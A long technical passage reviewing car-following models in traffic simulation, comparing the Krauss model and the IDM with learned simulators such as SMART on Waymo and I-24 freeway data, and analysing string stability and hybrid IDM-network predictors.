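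SUMO simulates its cars with the Krauß car-following model, which calculates the highest speed at which a follower could still stop behind its leader if the leader braked to a halt. The IDM calculates an acceleration instead.

Let $v$ be the follower's speed, $v_l$ the leader's speed, $s$ the gap, $s_0$ the gap at a standstill, $\tau$ the follower's reaction time and $b$ the deceleration of both cars. The follower travels $v\tau$ before it brakes and $v^2/(2b)$ while braking. The leader travels $v_l^2/(2b)$. The follower therefore stops in time if

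$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}\;\le\; s-s_0+\frac{v_l^2}{2b},$$

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

$$v_{\text{safe}}=-b\tau+\sqrt{b^2\tau^2+v_l^2+2b\,(s-s_0)}.$$

At each step, the car takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, its desired speed, and the speed it can reach by accelerating. The rule then subtracts a random amount from that speed to represent imperfect driving. SUMO uses a slightly modified version of this rule.

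Liang's typical values are a reaction time of 1 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a standstill gap of 2.5 m. If both cars are driving at 25 m/s and the follower is 40 m behind, its safe speed is 26.1 m/s, so it doesn't need to brake. If the leader is driving at 20 m/s instead, the safe speed falls to 21.9 m/s and the follower has to slow down by about 3 m/s. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, the shortest gap the rule allows is 27.5 m, a time gap of 1.1 s.

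Liang drew most of these parameters at random from chosen distributions rather than fitting them to Waymo's drivers. The main exception is a car's preferred speed relative to the speed limit, which comes from its recorded motion. About 95% of the reaction times lie between 0.82 and 1.22 s. At 25 m/s, that gives shortest time gaps of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 s. This range is narrower than that of the averages for Loulizi's seven drivers, although SUMO's random slowing adds some variation. Fitting the parameters would probably improve SUMO's score, so the comparison may understate how well the Krauß model can perform.

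### Eight seconds and sixty seconds

Liang compared SUMO's scores with published scores under the 2024 rules and ran three of the simulators for a full minute. TrafficBots is a learned simulator from an earlier generation than SMART.

| | SMART | SUMO | TrafficBots v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism over 8 s | 0.751 | 0.653 | 0.699 |
| Motion | 0.445 | 0.329 | 0.430 |
| Interaction | 0.805 | 0.715 | 0.711 |
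| Staying on the map | 0.857 | 0.759 | 0.836 |
| Collision rate over 60 s | 0.0035 | 0.0047 | 0.2507 |
| Off-road rate over 60 s | 0.0206 | 0.0073 | 0.1526 |

SMART is clearly ahead over 8 s. Its lead in interaction doesn't seem to depend on having learned Waymo's particular streets. When Wu and colleagues trained a copy only on nuPlan, a separate set of recordings, it still scored 0.781 for interaction on Waymo's scenes.

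It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from car-following. Collisions make up more than half of the interaction score, so a difference of 0.16 in the collision score alone would explain the whole gap between SMART and SUMO, but Liang gives only the group scores. SUMO also has handicaps unrelated to car-following. Its road network has no driveways or car parks, and Liang's program had to estimate each car's route and kept traffic lights as they were in the first second. Cars that didn't fit onto SUMO's roads stood still or continued at a constant speed.

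The results over 60 s support SMART more strongly. Its collision rate is slightly below that of a simulator whose cars choose their speed to avoid hitting the leader. Cars that ignored their leaders could hardly achieve this for a minute, so SMART's followers must respond to slowing traffic in some way. TrafficBots scored higher than SUMO over 8 s but collided about 50 times as often over 60 s, so a good score over 8 s doesn't guarantee stable traffic.

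However, the small difference between SMART and SUMO is weak evidence about car following. Liang's example of a SMART failure shows left-turning cars that don't yield to oncoming traffic and crash in the middle of a junction. The TrafficBots example shows a car ignoring a stop sign. Collisions like these are not evidence of how well a simulator reproduces the gap to the car ahead, and SUMO's remaining collisions may also come from junctions or from errors in the converted maps.

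Liang doesn't define the rates precisely either. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted collisions among all moving road users in much shorter simulations. In SMART's simulations, 3.13% of road users collided, compared with 0.56% in the recordings, where most of the apparent collisions are presumably measurement errors. If Liang had counted the same way, SMART would have had fewer collisions in a minute than the recordings have in nine seconds. Liang's rates may instead be the share of time that road users spend in collision, in which case they are useful only for comparing the three simulators with one another.

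### Why small errors accumulate

During training, SMART predicts each movement mostly from what real drivers did up to that moment, but in a simulation it predicts from its own earlier output, so its errors can add up. If a follower's half-second movements are on average 5 cm too long, the car drives 0.1 m/s too fast and loses 0.8 m of its gap in 8 s, or 6 m in a minute.

When a simulated car gets too close to the one ahead, the Krauß model and the IDM correct the error by reducing its speed. A neural network does the same only if it has learned how drivers respond when they are too close, which recordings rarely show.

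Montali and colleagues measured how the frequency of forecasts affects simulations with Wayformer, one of the predictors in the CausalAgents tests. They let each car follow its most likely forecast for a short time and then made a new forecast from the simulated positions. With two new forecasts per second, the realism score was 0.575. With ten, it fell to 0.338, and the average displacement error rose from 2.5 m to 6.8 m. More frequent forecasts should help a car react to the one ahead, but each new forecast also feeds the previous errors back into the network.

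This gave entrants a reason to make their cars less responsive. MTR+++, one of the best entries of 2023, made a new forecast only every two seconds and scored 0.608. A car in that simulator could take up to two seconds to react when the car ahead braked unexpectedly.

To make SMART more robust to its own errors, Wu and colleagues sometimes replaced a recorded movement with a similar one during training and continued from the resulting, slightly wrong position. This raised the interaction score from 0.696 to 0.747 for a network trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, but made almost no difference for one trained and tested on Waymo (0.807 before and 0.801 after). The problem has not gone away. The simulator in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which has no closed-loop training, scored 0.7145 under the 2025 rules. Most of its shortfall was in collisions and leaving the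 road, which the paper considers consistent with accumulating error.

### Training on the simulator's own output

A more direct remedy is to let the network drive during training and correct it from wherever it ends up. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) introduced a widely used version called CAT-K. At each step, the program takes the $K$ movements the network rates most likely and chooses the one that brings the car closest to its recorded position. The car still drifts slightly off the recorded path, in ways typical of that network. The network then learns which movement would bring the car back.

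This teaches a follower to recover from small errors but probably little about unusual leaders, because the target is always the real car's recorded position and the leader also stays close to its recorded path. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to using displacement error as a reward. If a simulated car gets into a dangerous situation, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

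Ahmadi and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which the network generates whole futures and training makes the movements in the better ones more likely. The reward is based on Waymo's realism score. Because that score applies to a group of futures, they recalculate it with each future left out in turn. A future gets a positive reward if leaving it out lowers the score by more than average.

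Pei and colleagues built SMART-R1, which combines both methods. They first fine-tune SMART with CAT-K. Then they subtract 0.77, roughly the network's usual score, from each simulation's realism score. If the result is positive, they train the network to make the simulation's movements more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A penalty keeps the network close to its earlier behaviour. They finish with a second round of CAT-K, because reinforcement learning can undo some of what the network learned from the recordings.

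Under the 2025 rules, leading entries scored as follows on the measurements most relevant to following. TrajTok has a different vocabulary of movements.

| | Speed | Acceleration | Distance to nearest object | Time to collision | Collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, no fine-tuning | 0.372 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.829 | 0.969 | 0.7814 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.392 | 0.830 | 0.970 | 0.7846 |
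| RLFTSim | 0.379 | 0.403 | 0.389 | 0.829 | 0.976 | 0.7844 |
| TrajTok | 0.382 | 0.399 | 0.392 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.392 | 0.830 | 0.971 | 0.7858 |

Fine-tuning with CAT-K slightly improves the speed and acceleration scores. Adding reinforcement learning barely changes the measurements related to following. SMART-R1 scores slightly lower on distance than SMART with CAT-K (0.3917 against 0.3922), and the largest part of its overall gain over the original SMART comes from staying on the road. RLFTSim is the best at avoiding collisions but not the best at keeping realistic distances.

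The top entries' scores also differ only slightly. SMART-R1 beats SMART with CAT-K by 0.0012. In a test on 2% of the validation scenes, Pei and colleagues found that changing the threshold from 0.77 to 0.78 lowered the score by 0.0013. Because the reward is the same score that ranks the entries, a higher rank is weak evidence that the traffic has become more realistic in ways the score doesn't measure.

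Scores for distance to the nearest object seem to have improved little between 2023 and 2025. The best entry of 2023 scored 0.383, while a copy of the recording scored 0.485 under the same rules. In 2025 the best score in the table was 0.392. The rules changed between those years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that simulators could still reproduce spacing much better.

Better input might improve learned simulators. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) add laser measurements of the surroundings to tracks and maps, and report that this makes the simulated traffic more realistic, with larger gains in scenes that are only partly observed. They point out that a driver may slow down because a corner blocks the view. A recording that reduces the scene to boxes and lines shows the car slowing but not why.

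Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for car-following. A leader may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle could not see, so a network trained on the recording may learn to make leaders brake for no reason. They also found that collisions among all moving road users were no lower for SMART with CAT-K (3.41%) than for the original SMART (3.13%). Their remedy, CRAFT, is a second network that rates possible movements before the simulator chooses one. It lowered collisions for SMART with CAT-K to 2.46%, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719.

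They attribute this fall to the benchmark, which gives higher scores to futures that stay close to the recording. Another reason may be that the 32 futures became much more alike, which lowers the realism score even if each future is plausible. In their results, the average future was 3.9 m from the recording and the best one 2.0 m before the change, compared with 3.5 m and 3.3 m afterwards. Across all road users, the distribution of speeds moved closer to the recordings, while the distribution of distances to the nearest road user moved slightly further from them. Wang and colleagues suspect that CRAFT's drivers now keep more space than real drivers do.

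## Learned and equation-based drivers on a Tennessee freeway

In Waymo's city scenes, a car's next move depends on junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians as well as on the car ahead. Freeway driving is mostly lane-keeping and following, which should suit a car-following equation such as the IDM. *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the IDM with SMART, the network that selects each vehicle's next half-second of movement from a fixed vocabulary, on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The team trained SMART on recordings of this road and scored both models with Waymo's realism measure. SMART scored higher, mainly because its cars stayed on the road.

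### Nine-second clips from roadside cameras

The recordings come from a 4.2-mile test stretch with four or five lanes in each direction. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its 276 pole-mounted cameras and the software that extracts each vehicle's track from the video. Jayawardana and colleagues cut 40 hours of westbound traffic from ten days into 570,000 clips of 9 s. Each clip has up to 32 vehicles and a map of the lanes.

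These tracks are noisier than Waymo's. Sun and wind shift the poles slightly, vehicles hide one another, and the software sometimes loses a vehicle or confuses it with another. The researchers removed physically impossible tracks but left much of the other noise in the training data, because traffic engineers usually have to work with such data. They cleaned the test clips more thoroughly.

The clips are an imperfect record of car-following. When two tracks came within one vehicle length of each other, the researchers deleted one of them. If the deleted track belonged to a real leader, its follower now seems to brake for no reason. The dataset's 3.29 million tracks also work out to only about six vehicles per clip. With those vehicles spread over four or five lanes, many would have no leader in the clip.

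### Four ways to train on noisy movements

SMART normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives a lower probability to the recorded movement. If camera jitter makes a steadily moving car seem to jump forward by 20 cm, this loss trains the network to predict jumps. Jayawardana and colleagues compared cross-entropy with three alternatives from image and language models.

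Label smoothing assigns 90% probability to the recorded movement and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary, so training pushes the network less strongly toward confidence in a wrong label. Focal loss multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded movement, so a movement predicted with 90% probability keeps a hundredth of its weight. This shifts the emphasis to movements the network predicts badly, which should help with rare events such as braking. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a penalty for probability given to other movements. With the chosen settings, that penalty never exceeds about 1, even when the label is wrong.

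The comparison also included the IDM, with parameters fitted to I-24 data, and a baseline in which each car kept its last recorded velocity. Higher values in the table are better, except for minADE.

| | Motion | Interaction | Map | Realism | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.759 | 0.819 | 0.537 | 0.700 | 4.06 m |
| Constant speed | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.543 | 0.689 | 4.22 m |
| SMART, cross-entropy | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.718 | 0.770 | 2.01 m |
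| SMART, label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.830 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 1.34 m |
| SMART, focal loss | 0.739 | 0.830 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 1.44 m |
| SMART, symmetric | 0.738 | 0.828 | 0.753 | 0.784 | 1.59 m |

### Staying on the road

The 2025 weights that Pei and colleagues list add up to 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map, and they reproduce all four of SMART's totals. The best version of SMART beats the IDM by 0.092. With these weights, the map score accounts for 0.083 of that gap, interaction adds 0.005 and motion subtracts 0.004. The published totals for the IDM and constant speed are both 0.008 lower than the weights imply, which leaves the last 0.008 of the gap unexplained.

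The IDM calculates only acceleration, so something else has to steer the car. Jayawardana and colleagues don't describe how their IDM cars steer, but these cars score about the same on the map as the constant-speed cars, which suggests that both kept going in the last recorded direction. At 25 m/s, a car covers 200 m in 8 s, so a 1° error in its heading puts it 3.5 m to the side, nearly a full lane. On a gentle curve with a radius of 2 km, a car that drives straight ahead over that distance ends up 10 m off its path.

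Keeping the IDM cars in their lanes would therefore probably remove most of SMART's lead. If the IDM had the best map score in the table and its other scores stayed the same, its weighted total would be 0.791, compared with 0.792 for SMART.

The interaction score is more relevant to following. The IDM scores 0.029 higher than constant speed, and the best versions of SMART score 0.011 higher than the IDM. By this measure, what SMART learned about other vehicles is at least as good as the equation. But the lead is small, and part of it may have nothing to do with following. Cars that drift out of their lanes will also hit vehicles beside them, which would lower the IDM's interaction score.

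### Why the equation scores higher on motion

Jayawardana and colleagues write that every version of SMART outperforms the two baselines. This is true of every column except motion, where both baselines beat all four versions. Half of the motion score concerns turning, and the paper gives no separate figures, so the score doesn't show whether the equation produces more realistic speeds and accelerations. A difference of 0.07 in one of the two turning measurements would be enough to produce the IDM's lead of 0.019. Cars that never turn should do well on those measurements on a fairly straight freeway.

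Constant speed scored only 0.001 worse than the IDM, so responding to the car ahead added almost nothing to the score. Constant velocity was far less realistic in the city tests by Montali and colleagues, although the rules changed between those tests and this one. Most cars on a freeway hold their speed for 8 s, and a simulated car that does the same will usually have about the right acceleration. The motion score is therefore a weak test of car-following on this road, whichever model scores best.

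One possible explanation for SMART's lower score is that braking is rare in the data. Jayawardana and colleagues found that slowing in stop-and-go traffic was comparatively rare in theirs. Focal loss, which gives more weight to whatever the network predicts badly, should have helped with that, but it raised the motion score only from 0.735 to 0.739. It may also have done some harm by giving more weight to jitter, which is hard to predict too.

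Camera noise probably explains part of the difference. A network that reproduces jitter from its training data scores worse on cleaner test clips, whereas the IDM moves cars smoothly even if its parameters come from noisy tracks. Label smoothing closed about a fifth of the gap to the IDM. That figure may understate the effect of noise, because smoothing makes the network less confident without removing jitter from the tracks.

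The vocabulary may also contribute. SMART had 512 movements here, half as many as in the 7-million-parameter version trained on Waymo's data. If two neighbouring movements differ in length by 10 cm, switching from one to the other changes a car's speed by 0.2 m/s within half a second, an acceleration of 0.4 m/s². The simulated car can't exactly match a driver who slows at 0.1 m/s², so it has to approximate this by switching occasionally.

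Pei and colleagues attribute TrajTok's good map scores and weaker motion scores on Waymo's data to its partly rule-based vocabulary. TrajTok's motion score was only about 0.004 lower than that of SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K. Jayawardana and colleagues did not vary vocabulary size, so its effect on I-24 is unknown. In Liang's city tests, SMART scored well above the equation-based simulator SUMO on motion, so the equation's advantage on I-24 does not extend to all roads.

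### Stop-and-go waves

Waymo's measure scores each vehicle separately, but car-following also affects how traffic moves along a whole line of cars. On a crowded freeway, one driver may brake slightly, the next a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop. Drivers at the front of the jam then pull away while others join at the rear, so the jam travels backwards along the road as a wave. Such a wave can form without an accident or a bottleneck.

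*Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling*, a review of measurements, reports that wide jams travel backward at 15 ± 5 km/h, with periods of 4 to 20 minutes. On I-24, Gloudemans and colleagues measured shorter periods of 1.8, 2.1 and 5 minutes behind three traffic events, where speeds rose and fell by 17, 24 and 55 km/h respectively.

Such waves are common on this road. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 trajectories and nine weeks of weekday rush hours from 2024. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) reports average speeds of only 27 to 38 mph in recordings from six weekdays in late 2022.

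*Car following behavioral stochasticity analysis and modelling* (2019) analyses field experiments in which oscillations appeared spontaneously in a line of human drivers and grew from car to car. A simulator that captures how people follow other cars should reproduce this growth as well as avoid collisions.

### When a disturbance grows

A line of cars is string stable if speed disturbances shrink from car to car. This depends on how strongly drivers respond to the gap, their own speed and the leader's speed.

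Start with identical drivers at the same speed and with constant gaps. Let the leader's speed change slightly by $u_l$, the follower's by $u$, and the gap by $y$. For small changes, a car-following model without a reaction time reduces to

$$\dot u=f_s\,y+f_v\,u+f_l\,u_l,\qquad \dot y=u_l-u.$$

Here $f_s$ is the extra acceleration per extra metre of gap, and $f_l$ is the extra acceleration per extra m/s of the leader's speed. The response to the follower's own speed, $f_v$, is negative because a faster driver accelerates less.

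Now let the leader's speed oscillate with angular frequency $\omega$, which is $2\pi$ divided by the period. Once the motion settles, the follower oscillates at the same frequency, and taking a time derivative amounts to multiplying by $i\omega$. The equation for the gap then gives $y=(u_l-u)/(i\omega)$. Substituting this into the equation for acceleration and solving for the ratio of the two speeds gives

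$$G=\frac{u}{u_l}=\frac{f_s+i\omega f_l}{f_s-\omega^2-i\omega f_v},\qquad |G|^2=\frac{f_s^2+\omega^2f_l^2}{(f_s-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2f_v^2}.$$

The disturbance does not grow if $|G|\le 1$, which means that the numerator is no larger than the denominator. The term $f_s^2$ appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing the rest by $\omega^2$ leaves

$$f_v^2-f_l^2\;\ge\;2f_s-\omega^2.$$

Slow oscillations are the hardest to damp, because $\omega^2$ is then close to zero. Disturbances of every frequency die out only if

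$$f_v^2-f_l^2\;\ge\;2f_s.$$

Let $\tau$ be the extra gap a driver wants for each extra m/s of speed, which is close to the time gap. In steady following, $-f_v=f_l+\tau f_s$, so the condition becomes $\tau(\tau f_s+2f_l)\ge 2$. Longer time gaps and a stronger response to the leader's speed both make the condition easier to meet. A driver who reacts mainly to the gap slows down late, because the gap shrinks only after the leader has slowed, and must then drive more slowly than the leader to restore it.

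Tests of adaptive cruise control are consistent with this. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) simulated lines of cars using models fitted to real systems. For almost all the vehicles, disturbances grew faster at the shortest following setting than at the longest.

The IDM's string stability depends on its parameters. With the parameters from the earlier worked example and a steady speed of 15 m/s, $f_s$ is 0.077 per s², $f_v$ is −0.608 per s and $f_l$ is 0.479 per s. The left side of the condition is 0.140 and the right side is 0.153, so the line is slightly unstable. Oscillations with periods longer than about 54 s grow, and one with a period of 2.1 minutes grows by 0.2% per car. Doubling the maximum acceleration to 2 m/s² raises the left side to 0.41 and the right side to 0.31, which makes the line stable. Jayawardana and colleagues do not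 report their fitted parameters, so nobody can do the same calculation for their IDM.

Reaction time makes it harder for a line of cars to stay stable. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* simulated a line of 100 cars whose drivers had a reaction time. The line stayed stable up to a reaction time of 0.8 s, or 1.3 s if each driver responded to the five cars ahead instead of only the nearest one. Lines of up to 1,000 cars had the same 0.8 s limit, so 100 cars are enough for this kind of test.

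String stability alone does not prove good car-following. Cars that keep a constant speed whatever the leader does also satisfy the condition, because all three sensitivities are zero. They pass on no disturbance, but they can run into one another.

### Why 9-second clips cannot test this

After one second of history, each I-24 clip leaves 8 s to simulate, which is 7% of the shortest wave period that Gloudemans and colleagues measured and 3% of the longest. Li and colleagues estimated that, in pairs of human drivers in the Lyft data, the follower repeats the leader's slowing about 1.5 s later on average. If each driver on I-24 did the same, a disturbance would reach only the fifth follower before the clip ended. With growth of 0.2% per car, a speed swing of 24 km/h would grow by about 0.3 km/h, far too little to affect the score.

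Every clip also begins with the recorded positions and speeds, so any wave in it came from real drivers. The simulator only has to continue that wave for 8 s before the next clip starts from real traffic. A simulator whose waves would fade within ten minutes could score as well as one whose waves persist. Even Liang's 60 s simulations are shorter than one wave period on I-24.

The full recordings would allow a better test. Researchers could fill the whole stretch with simulated cars, let recorded vehicles lead each lane, feed in new cars at the upstream end and run the simulation for half an hour. They could then compare the period, speed range and backward speed of the simulated waves with those measured on the same road.

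### Learned followers in long lines

Researchers have simulated long lines of simpler learned followers, which respond to only one car ahead. A neural network has no short formula from which to derive $f_s$, $f_v$ and $f_l$ by hand, but software can calculate how its output changes with each input. *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models* uses this to predict stability. Its predictions completely matched simulations for two networks, one using only the current situation and the other a series of past moments. Networks that use past moments need their own version of the stability condition, and so would SMART, which also uses past movements.

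Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, built stability into the training. They asked a large language model, DeepSeek V2.5, for the right acceleration in 10,000 car-following situations and trained a small network on the answers. They penalized one version for responding in the wrong direction, such as braking in response to a wider gap. That version was still string unstable at every steady speed and gap they examined.

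Wang and colleagues then ran 100 copies of this network as a line of cars moving at 5 m/s. The front car slowed by 1.5 m/s over 3 s and sped up again, and the dip in speed grew as it passed back along the line. When they added the stability condition to the training loss, the dip shrank from car to car.

The network reproduced recorded gaps best with a moderate weight on the stability condition, but it was not yet stable at that weight. Wang and colleagues chose a higher weight, which made the network stable everywhere and less accurate at reproducing the gaps. This is a sensible choice for controlling an autonomous vehicle, but a predictor of human drivers should probably keep some of the instability, since real traffic has it too.

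The same caution applies to *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), in which five simulated followers smoothed out the speed changes of a fluctuating leader and of a real driver recorded in Naples. Their training rewarded good driving, so the result does not show that they drive like people. The marginally stable line in *When Context Is Not Enough* is more relevant because its network learned from human driving.

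Two other 2025 studies compared learned car-following models with real lines of cars. The network in *Knowledge-data fusion dominated vehicle platoon dynamics modeling and analysis* amplified disturbances when the traffic oscillated, as real lines do. In the simulations of *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*, the mean squared position error was on average 127% larger in a line with severe oscillations than in one with mild oscillations, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 50% larger.

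A learned car-following model can also be a formula. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, searched more than 10,000 candidate expressions for the one that best predicts acceleration in the noisy NGSIM recordings. The main term is the hyperbolic tangent of the speed difference, so the response levels off when the difference is large. They tested two of their formulas and the IDM in a line of 13 cars whose leader slowed from 22 to 14 m/s and then recovered. The dip in speed at the rear was 1.06 and 1.11 times as large as at the front with the learned formulas, and 1.72 times with the IDM.

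This comparison favours the formulas less than it appears to. Fitting the IDM pushed three of its five parameters to the edge of the allowed range, including the comfortable braking rate, at 6 m/s², so this was an unusual IDM. The cars also started 25 m apart at 22 m/s, a time gap of at most 1.1 s, whereas the shorter formula settles at 2.4 s. Cars using that formula were probably still dropping back when the leader braked, which would make the dip at the rear look larger.

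Abassi and colleagues also calculate that the shorter formula amplifies oscillations with periods above 39 s, which they see as matching human traffic jams. Their calculation omits the fact that the time gap used in the formula changes with the follower's own speed as well as with the distance. Including this at their speed of 15 m/s gives 0.080 for $f_v^2-f_l^2$, which exceeds the 0.026 for $2f_s$, so the formula is string stable and small disturbances die out. The simulated waves also moved backwards at 33 to 35 m/s with the two formulas, about eight times the 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) measured on real roads.

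Abassi and colleagues also ran single followers for 30 s behind recorded leaders. The longer formula has extra terms that improve its fit to recorded accelerations, but cars using it hit the leader in 44.5% of runs, compared with 34.4% for a car at constant speed, 3.5% for the shorter formula and 0.01% for the IDM. They attribute the high rate to having fitted the formula to acceleration 0.8 s in the future, which is not the braking a driver needs at the current moment. Adding a rule that forces braking when the time to collision falls below 1.5 s reduced the longer formula's collision rate to 2.5%. With that rule, it had the smallest speed error after 30 s, at 5.3 m/s compared with 9.2 m/s for the IDM.

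## Predictors that contain a car-following equation

A network that learns car-following only from recordings may respond wrongly in situations the recordings rarely contain. The IDM responds to the leader in every situation, but with one set of parameters it treats all drivers alike. Many researchers have combined networks with the IDM, hoping to keep the equation's dependable response and the network's closer fit to real drivers. The review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) lists several of these hybrids and calls them a promising direction.

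### Penalties, corrections and parameters

In the earlier example, the follower is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a leader that has slowed to 20 m/s. The IDM gives an acceleration of −4.4 m/s², but the recorded driver might have braked at only 2 m/s².

A penalty method uses the equation only during training. The loss measures how far the network's acceleration $f$ is from both the recorded acceleration and the equation's:

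$$L=\mu\,(f-a_{\text{rec}})^2+(1-\mu)\,(f-a_{\text{eq}})^2.$$

This is smallest at $f=\mu a_{\text{rec}}+(1-\mu)a_{\text{eq}}$. With $\mu$ = 0.7, the network learns to brake at 2.7 m/s² here, harder than the real driver did. When there are plenty of good recordings, the penalty therefore pulls the network away from the right answer. It is more useful when recordings are few or noisy. *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models* (Mo, Shi and Di, 2020) also applies the penalty to invented combinations of gap and speeds that have no recording. Like FollowGen's spacing penalties, the equation is used only during training.

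A residual method keeps the equation in the finished predictor and trains the network to correct it. In the example, the network should add 2.4 m/s² to the IDM's output. In *A Physics Enhanced Residual Learning (PERL) Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Long, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argue that corrections are easier to learn from little data because they vary less than accelerations do.

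In a parameter method, the network uses the past few moments of driving to estimate the driver's parameters, such as desired time gap and comfortable braking. The IDM then uses these parameters to compute the acceleration.

### IDM-Follower

Mo and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated followers generated with the IDM plus random noise. The penalty reduced mean squared error by 16.80% in emergency braking and 1.26% in cruising, compared with the same network trained without it. It was unlikely to do harm here, because it pulled the network towards the equation that had produced the data. Even so, the best weight on the equation shrank towards zero as the training data grew.

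Wang and Feng (2022) applied the penalty to whole trajectories in *IDM-Follower*. Their network receives 8 s of the leader's positions and speeds and outputs the follower's positions for the same 8 s, so like TransFollower it needs the leader's future. They used simulated traffic from SUMO and NGSIM recordings of Lankershim Boulevard, a Los Angeles street with traffic lights. To imitate satellite positioning, they added errors averaging 1.8, 5.6 or 10.5 m to the training positions, then scored the forecasts against the correct positions. The table gives RMSE in metres.

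| Weight on data / IDM | SUMO, small errors | SUMO, medium | NGSIM, small | NGSIM, medium | NGSIM, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.37 | 7.40 | 3.52 | 6.13 | 12.83 |
| 70% / 30% | 2.32 | 5.58 | 3.52 | 5.56 | 11.79 |
| 50% / 50% | 3.83 | 5.41 | 4.69 | 7.54 | 13.43 |
| 30% / 70% | 4.87 | 7.66 | 6.67 | 10.99 | 15.56 |
| IDM alone | 4.99 | 5.93 | 5.75 | 5.74 | 12.86 |

When position errors were small, adding the IDM reduced the network's prediction error by 5 cm on simulated traffic and not at all on real traffic. It helped more when position errors were larger. But with a 70% weight on the IDM, the NGSIM hybrid did worse than either the IDM or the network alone at every error level.

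The form of the loss may explain some of this. Wang and Feng add root-mean-square distances, not squared ones. A network that could fit any trajectory would then minimize the loss by exactly reproducing the recording if the data have more than half the weight, or the IDM trajectory if they have less. With squared distances, it would blend the two. The SUMO column with small errors fits this well, since the 70% / 30% version scores almost the same as the network alone and the 30% / 70% version almost the same as the IDM.

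The improvement at the largest error level has little to do with car-following. The errors added at that level are mostly a constant offset of 10.8 m, with a fluctuation of only about 1.2 m around it. A network trained on positions that are off by 10.8 m will be off by roughly that much when tested against correct positions.

The data also have problems. Wang and Feng treat the IDM as SUMO's default model, but the default is the Krauß model. Unless they changed the setting, their "true" IDM parameters are not from the equation that generated the simulated traffic, which would explain why the IDM alone does so badly on it. For NGSIM, they list 1,730 training, 494 validation and 741 test pairs. That makes 2,965, but the dataset has only 2,472. If these numbers are right, some pairs were in more than one group.

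How well the equation's parameters fit the traffic also matters. Wang and Feng took their IDM parameters for NGSIM from an earlier study. When they substituted a set that fitted the street less well, the error of the 70% / 30% version with small position errors rose from 3.52 m to 4.04 m, which was worse than using no equation.

### The Karlsruhe parameter predictor

In *Data-Driven Online Estimation of Driver Model Parameters for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Fischer and Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology present a parameter method designed for planners. Some planners, such as those that use Monte Carlo tree search, test thousands of possible plans for the autonomous vehicle before each decision. An ordinary prediction network would have to run again for every plan to forecast how the surrounding traffic would respond. Fischer and Stiller run their network once to estimate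 each driver's IDM parameters and then reuse these for all the plans.

The repeated part takes little computation. A 6 s forecast in steps of 0.12 s requires 50 evaluations of the IDM, so 5,000 plans require 250,000 evaluations per surrounding vehicle. Each evaluation takes at most a few dozen arithmetic operations, so a modern processor should finish all 250,000 in milliseconds.

The network receives only the gap, the follower's speed and the leader's speed, over a short history. Fischer and Stiller compared four network types, from a plain network that uses the last five observations to a transformer that uses the whole track. They also compared two kinds of output. In the direct version, the network sets each parameter anywhere in a wide range, for example a desired time gap between 0 and 10 s. In the prototype version, it outputs three weights that add up to one, and the parameters are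 the weighted average of those of three fixed driver types.

The last two rows of the table apply these types to the same pair of cars as before, with the follower at 25 m/s and a gap of 40 m.

| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed, relative to current speed | −0.4 m/s | +3.6 m/s | +7.6 m/s |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| Desired time gap | 1.8 s | 1.4 s | 0.7 s |
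| Minimum gap | 4 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Comfortable braking | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Acceleration, leader at 25 m/s | −1.6 m/s² | −0.7 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| Acceleration, leader at 20 m/s | −7.8 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | −0.9 m/s² |

Behind the slower leader, the forecast ranges from an emergency stop to lifting off the accelerator, depending on the estimate of the driver. A driver who is half normal and half aggressive brakes at 2.6 m/s². The prototypes also tie the parameters together, so the network cannot represent someone who follows closely but accelerates gently.

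Fischer and Stiller trained the networks on the highD motorway recordings to match each driver's next acceleration, then used the estimated parameters to simulate 6 s of driving. The simulation assumes that the leader's acceleration stays at its current value for 1.5 s and then fades to zero by 2.5 s. It is a real forecast because, unlike TransFollower and IDM-Follower, it doesn't use the leader's recorded future.

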